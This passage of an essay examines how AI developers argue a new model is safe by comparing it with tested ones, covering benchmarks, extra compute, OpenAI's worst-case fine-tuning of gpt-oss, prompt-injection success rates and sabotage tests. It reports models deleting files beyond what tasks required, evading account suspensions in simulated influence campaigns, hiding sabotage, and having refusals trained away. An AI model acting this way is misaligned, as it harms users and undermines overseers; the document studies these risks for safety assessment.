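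Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Filtering weakens the comparison argument if R's data was filtered and N's was not. R's low score on virology would then reflect missing knowledge more than a lack of ability, and N could be much better at virology with the same general score. A related problem arises when anyone can fine-tune a model after release, because fine-tuning may restore some of the capability that filtering removed.

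Highly specialised models are an extreme case, because a general index gives no useful limit on what they can do. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took a drug discovery model and reversed its goal, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known and new agents. Such a model would score near zero on a general benchmark, because it only generates molecules. Evo models, which are similarly narrow, have designed complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Developers therefore shouldn't use the comparison argument across different kinds of model, however large the difference in general ability.

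### What common benchmarks cover

Prandi and colleagues examined how well common benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice asks providers to consider. They chose five benchmarks from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported for their models, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model sorted the questions by capability and tendency, and human experts labeled a sample of 597 to check the model's sorting.

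On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned its reliability. That leaves about 7% for everything else in the Code's lists, including cyberattacks and weapons. None of the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

These figures overstate the problem for an index like the AECI. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out tests of coding and mathematics, which are relevant to hacking and AI research. Almost 60% of their questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and another 30% from a test of social bias. The AECI draws on more varied benchmarks, including some that require a model to work through long tasks with software tools.

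A benchmark can also predict a skill that it does not cover. For example, scores on a programming test can be related to hacking ability even if the test has no hacking questions. But someone has to measure that relationship, and the developer can't assume it just because programming and hacking both involve computers. The findings of Prandi and colleagues matter most for capabilities such as evading oversight. If neither the index nor any other test covers a capability, the developer has no data to check whether general scores predict it.

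### Adding tests of the dangerous subject

The best way to address these problems is to ask that N score lower than R on automated tests of the dangerous subject as well as on general performance, as the LessWrong post on Opus 4.8 proposed. Even one reasonably good test helps a lot. In the invented example with uncorrelated deviations, N had a 6.7% chance of crossing the threshold of 102. Suppose an automated test measures D with a standard error of 2, and N scores 96. Combining that result with N's general score gives an estimate of about 96.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, which lowers that chance to 0.04%. The test reassures the developer as much as a correlation of 0.8 would, and the developer does not need to know how similar the two models' training was.

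The calculation assumes that the test measures the dangerous capability without bias, but even a test in the right subject can badly understate the difference between two models. On CyberGym, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws and Mythos Preview 83.1%, a gap of about four points. The same models differ by 62 points in full Firefox exploits. A developer might treat a new model's four-point lead over its reference on CyberGym as minor, even though the new model could be eight times better at building exploits. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym because the leading models score close to the maximum.

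A short time limit can also hide a difference between models. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real software flaws, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw, but fell further behind when each had six.

In biology, too, models with similar test scores can perform differently on a longer project. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, so Anthropic also compared them on a longer design task. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to a protein that regulates muscle growth but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early snapshot of Opus 5 twice. In one run, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and did no visible work for the last eight hours. Anthropic took this as evidence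 that Mythos 5 was still more useful for developing new weapons.

Mowshowitz wasn't convinced, arguing that no capable user would let a model sit idle for eight hours in an expensive project without stepping in, and that better instructions or a lower effort setting might have prevented the failures. He has a point about the size of the difference, which three runs cannot establish anyway. But the project did test whether a model can keep a long piece of research on course, which the shorter tasks had missed.

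Automated tests also run entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at tasks related to making a virus. The studies used different tasks and probably different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a model's lower score on digital tasks is weak evidence about how much it would help someone in a laboratory, and Chan and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a single benchmark or group of users.

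### Checking the rule on earlier models

A developer can also find out how often the third premise has held in the past. It takes models that have already gone through the dangerous-capability tests, pretends that one of each pair is untested, and checks whether the model with the lower general score also did worse on those tests. The five models in the table above form ten pairs:

| Test | Pairs in which the model with the lower index score did worse |
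|---|---|
| Firefox, full exploit | 8 of 10 |
| ExploitBench | 9 of 10 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 8 of 10 |

The rule held in 25 of 30 comparisons. It would hold in about half if the index were unrelated to the dangerous skills. Two of the five exceptions involve Mythos 5 and Opus 5, whose index scores are practically tied. Without that pair, there are three exceptions in 27 comparisons. Two of these are differences of 0.03 or less on the virology test. The third is large: Mythos Preview produced full Firefox exploits 18 percentage points more often than Opus 5, despite scoring almost four points lower on the index.

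The sizes of the exceptions are more useful than their number because they give a rough idea of *e*. It looks small on virology questions, but in building exploits it may be 18 points or more, and the tie between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 would make it 36. With these results, a developer could reasonably use a general comparison to predict a virology score, but should test exploit-building directly, as Anthropic does.

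Five models are too few to settle the question, and the ten pairs are not independent, because each model appears in four of them. A developer would need 59 independent pairs without a serious exception to be 95% confident that exceptions occur less than 5% of the time. The tests are also stand-ins. A developer would learn more from pairs in which experts had tested both models, but Anthropic's expert exercises varied from one Mythos model to the next. A developer could build up the evidence needed for the third premise by repeating one expert exercise unchanged on each new reference model and recording the result predicted from the index before the experts start.

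## Differences in access, tools and later training

The comparisons so far mostly assumed that people would use both models in the same way. But when people use N, it may have better tools, more time or more computing power than R had in its tests, so the argument needs its fourth premise.

Let *g* be the most that N could gain from better conditions. N's dangerous capability could then be as high as D(R) + *e* + *g*, so the developer needs *e* + *g* to be smaller than R's headroom. In the invented attack on the power company, R completed 6 stages and the threshold was 12. If *e* is one stage, *g* can be at most four stages. The developer can estimate *g* by experiment, or test R from the start in the conditions that N's users will have.

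Wider access changes how many people will try to misuse a model and where they will use it but, unlike new tools or later training, does not make the model more capable. A judgment about capability can therefore still hold after access changes, though the risk may need to be reassessed.

### From selected partners to the public

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to everyone, but it had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. By June 2026 there were about 200 of them, including the US government, according to Reuters' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. Suppose a restricted model has 100,000 users, a public one has 50 million, and one user in a million is a serious attacker. The public model would have 50 attackers and the restricted one would have 0.1. Even if the public model were only half as useful to each attacker, it would give attackers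 250 times as much help in total. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that partners are no more trustworthy than the public.)

This difference in access barely weakens Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons, because the company had judged that the risk would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. Access mattered more for the risk that a model might act against people's intentions. Anthropic had analysed six "risk pathways", or ways Mythos Preview might do serious harm by acting like this. For Opus 4.8, it considered two more, in which the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments, the latter for example by shaping the information that officials see.

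Anthropic thought both unlikely, mainly because it had found no sign in its tests that Opus 4.8 had goals of that kind. It added that its terms forbid other leading developers from using Claude for such research, and that governments adopt new technology cautiously. It considered monitoring only a weak protection in both cases, because it sees much less of what happens at other organisations than at its own.

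For these two pathways, Anthropic also changed the reference model. It compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, previously its most capable public model, and judged the improvement too small to raise the risk significantly. Opus 4.7 is the better reference here because the same customers could already use it. But Opus 4.8 is more capable than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic had to argue that a known increase in capability did not matter much, rather than that N was no more capable than R.

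Mowshowitz took the additions as a sign that Anthropic's pathways are only examples, so dismissing all of them would not rule out the wider danger. He also doubted that governments would stay cautious, because they will increasingly need Claude or its rivals to keep up. He argued that a model can influence a decision even when nobody directly follows its advice.

The way a model is used can also change after its release. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, one of its managers told Reuters that if a student asked the model to find flaws in a piece of software, it would refuse and Opus 4.8 would respond instead. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, but within weeks of its release it was also handling requests that Anthropic did not want its stronger model to answer.

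A numerical example illustrates Mowshowitz's worry about withheld models. Suppose R completes 17 stages of the attack on the power company, so the developer withholds it, and N completes 14. The developer can truthfully announce that N is weaker than its best model, but it is about to release N to the public even though N is over the threshold of 12.

Anthropic's handling of hacking supports Mowshowitz's view that it had not done this with Mythos Preview. For hacking, it tested Opus 4.8 with and without the filters that customers would face, instead of clearing the model by comparison. The filters cut the model's success rate on CyberGym to 1.0% and stopped it from making any progress in the Firefox test. More generally, a developer could guard against the problem by asking, before it uses any reference model, whether it would release that model to the same people and with the same safeguards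 as the new one.

### The same model with more computing power

Some companies sell a more expensive version of a model that uses more computing power on each question. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with what OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls "parallel test time compute". With this method, the model typically makes several attempts at a problem at once, and software combines them or picks the best one.

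The gain can be large. Suppose the standard version solves a hard problem 40% of the time. Five independent attempts would include at least one correct answer 92% of the time. If the software then picked a correct answer in four out of five of those cases, the Pro version would succeed about 74% of the time. When a developer uses the standard version's results to judge the Pro version, R is therefore weaker than N, so the second premise is false and the developer must show that the gain is smaller than R's headroom.

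OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. It took a similar approach in 2025 with gpt-5-thinking-pro, its name for the GPT-5 reasoning model running with parallel computing. It tested that version on biology because the standard version was already near the High threshold and the extra computing power could raise some scores. Deciding what to test this way is sensible, because a gain that would be harmless far below the threshold could matter close to it, but it depends on OpenAI knowing how close the standard version is to the threshold.

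In March 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for GPT-5.4 Pro, which it released on the same day. In a LessWrong post titled *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They compared published scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on five general benchmarks. GPT-5.4 Pro led on four, including ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where it scored 83.3% and Gemini scored 77.1%.

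They expected Pro to lead on the Virology Capabilities Test as well. That prediction, like the comparison argument, depends on a link between general and dangerous ability, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it without running the test. They had discovered the issue by accident when they spent $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro on biology research tasks instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking, and noticed how much better it did. They found no published safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro either.

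The authors later added a prominent correction after a commenter pointed out that a Pro model is probably the standard model with extra software around it, and that OpenAI had released Pro versions without separate cards since at least o3-pro in 2025. On this view, OpenAI's tests of the standard model should already show that it is safe even when an attacker builds similar software. The authors conceded they should have looked into what Pro was. They still recommended that an independent team run quick safety tests on every major release, because the best complete system can be meaningfully more capable than the model alone.

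Pro's weights had been tested, contrary to what the title suggested, and customers can approximate a Pro setting by asking the standard model the same question many times. But that is a reason to test the standard model with a large computing budget, and results from a small budget are weak evidence about either version. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a related objection to the handling of o3-pro. He argued that the point of a "system card" is that the model is not the only thing that matters, and that a company that skips a full assessment should say so and explain why.

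The missing tests may have made little difference to the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the standard model already had protections for High capability in cybersecurity. If Pro had them too, the open question was whether its extra computing power could take it past the Critical threshold. Even Mahajan and the co-author thought Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters.

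OpenAI published some results for GPT-5.5 Pro in April. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz mostly accepted OpenAI's use of proxies, but noted that Pro did far better than the standard model in many of the charts on dangerous capabilities. The charts left out GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers could not tell how much Pro had improved. GPT-5.4 Pro would be the natural reference model for GPT-5.5 Pro, since it has a similar computing budget.

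The tested and released versions can also differ because training continues after the tests. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests for o1, its first full reasoning model, on a near-final version before releasing the model in December 2024. It judged that the results still applied to the released version because the later changes were incremental. This judgment is a small comparison argument, and it is fairly safe if the developer reruns some automated tests on the final version.

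### What attackers could add to gpt-oss

Once a model is available, people build better tools for it and train it further. Better software alone greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.6's on the kernel test. Gains on dangerous tasks can be much smaller, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it tried to make its model as dangerous as possible.

That model, gpt-oss-120b, has open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. Before releasing it, OpenAI studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, expertise in machine learning and the ability to collect specialised data. The attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training.

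OpenAI acted as this attacker. It first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until the model refused almost none of them. For biology, it then trained the model to search the web and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and web access. It compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model it had judged to be below the High threshold, and with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

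The biology scores rose substantially. On long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding web search. Much of the gain *g* was therefore ability the model already had but its refusals had hidden.

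Training the model on hacking raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. It did not try to search the web in 74% of its attempts. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early.

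OpenAI also tried to improve the model with methods that take fewer resources. Having it imitate successful solutions, or choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Taking the most common answer from many attempts did not improve the biology scores. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If it had a 20% chance on every challenge, seven attempts would be enough, so the estimate implies that it almost never solves some of them. An attacker could make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code in private, but would probably be noticed making that many on a live network.

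### What the gpt-oss comparison could show

The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on every internal test except a set of questions on practical biology knowledge, where it scored one point higher. It also scored below o3 in hacking, except on simulated networks that neither model could break into without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold even after this training.

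OpenAI handled the fourth premise well. It put gpt-oss in the most dangerous conditions it could devise, rather than assuming that people would use it in the same conditions as o3. It then compared gpt-oss with o3 as OpenAI had assessed it. If N scores no higher than R even in conditions that favor N, the developer no longer needs a separate estimate of *g*. OpenAI also compared the models on the dangerous subjects themselves, so the argument relied much less on general ability.

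The conclusion is weaker for biology than for hacking. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average. Because it did not score clearly below o3, the conclusion depends on how far o3 itself was below the High threshold. That gap may have been small, since OpenAI had begun treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High only weeks before releasing gpt-oss.

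Real attackers might also do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tools were simple and that their training data were limited and included no unknown flaws in real software. Other researchers have improved hacking results with software that divides a task among several copies of a model. An attacker might also add back biology material that OpenAI had filtered out or cut before the original training, though there is some evidence that this would not bring a quick gain. OpenAI's o4-mini had about the same general scores as gpt-oss without the same cuts to its biology data, but it did no better on biology tests after OpenAI removed both models' refusals.

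OpenAI used the comparison with the Chinese models for a different purpose, to judge whether gpt-oss would add much to the danger from models that people could already download (its marginal risk). OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was and so overstated the added risk. Even so, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with at least one rival on most of the internal biology tests. It was clearly ahead on one, in which models diagnose failed experiments from unpublished protocols. It also beat DeepSeek's model by three to five points on the SecureBio tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological risk from open models.

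Estimating *g* matters more for open weights because the developer cannot limit it later. If customers find a dangerous new use for a model hosted by the developer, the developer can change the filters, shorten sessions, restrict fine-tuning or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer, where users would soon remove filters like those that reduced Opus 4.8's CyberGym score to 1.0%. A verdict on an open model therefore has to hold for tools and training methods not yet invented, while one on a closed model only has to hold until the developer next reviews it.

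### Why a weaker model can behave worse

A model that is less capable than another may still refuse fewer harmful requests or be easier for an attacker to take over. One way to take over a model is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI system that reads it for a user follows them. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview for both weaknesses. The injection results below are for models with safeguards on and reasoning enabled.

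| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests handled safely | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Malicious computer-use tasks refused | 81.7% | 93.8% |
| Injection attempts that succeeded, computer use | 5.11% | 0.32% |
| Test cases with at least one success in 200 attempts, computer use | 57.1% | 21.4% |
| Injection attempts that succeeded, coding | 2.09% | 0.0% |
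| Injection attempts that succeeded, web browsing | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The models were about equally safe in ordinary chat and about equally likely to refuse malicious coding requests. But when they could operate a computer, Opus 4.8 went along with almost three times as many malicious tasks. Anthropic attributes this mainly to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start a task without considering its purpose. For instance, it tended to treat requests to collect public data about people as simple technical jobs.

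The computer-use injection test had only 14 cases. Attackers succeeded at least once in eight of them against Opus 4.8 and in three against Mythos Preview, a gap that would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the models were equally vulnerable. The coding test is stronger evidence because it had 40 cases. With 200 attempts per case, the attacker succeeded in 15 cases against Opus 4.8 and in none against Mythos Preview.

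Opus 4.8's lower general ability does not offset its greater vulnerability to prompt injection. In computer use, a single injection attempt was 16 times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against the other model. If attackers tried equally often, the total harm would be equal only if each takeover of Opus 4.8 did a sixteenth of the damage. Opus 4.8 scored 2.8 points lower on a general index, which is no reason to expect so large a difference in damage.

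In the web browsing test, the safeguards determined which model was safer. Without them, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, but with them Opus 4.8 was safer. However, the attackers had developed their methods against Opus 4.7, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

Persistence is another trait that a general score may not reflect. Anthropic tested versions of both models without safeguards by having them run fake political campaigns on a simulated social network that tried to detect and suspend their accounts. In a campaign to discourage people from voting, Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the criteria for success and Mythos Preview met 59.5%. In a campaign to inflame social divisions, the figures were 55.1% and 42.1%. The two models' content was about equally good, but Opus 4.8 recovered better from suspensions and other obstacles. The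 released versions of both models refused these tasks almost immediately, so the danger depends on whether someone can get past the refusals.

A comparison of capabilities is more useful for harms that require skill. To sabotage a project without being caught, a model has to hide what it is doing. Opus 4.8 was much worse at this than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and extra training meant to bring out the skill did not significantly improve its performance. Anthropic therefore used this lower ability as part of its case that Opus 4.8 was unlikely to cause serious harm on its own initiative. The other part was separate tests of the model's behaviour, which Anthropic needed because careless harm takes very little skill. For example, people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release reported that it sometimes deleted files when it was debatable whether the task required it.
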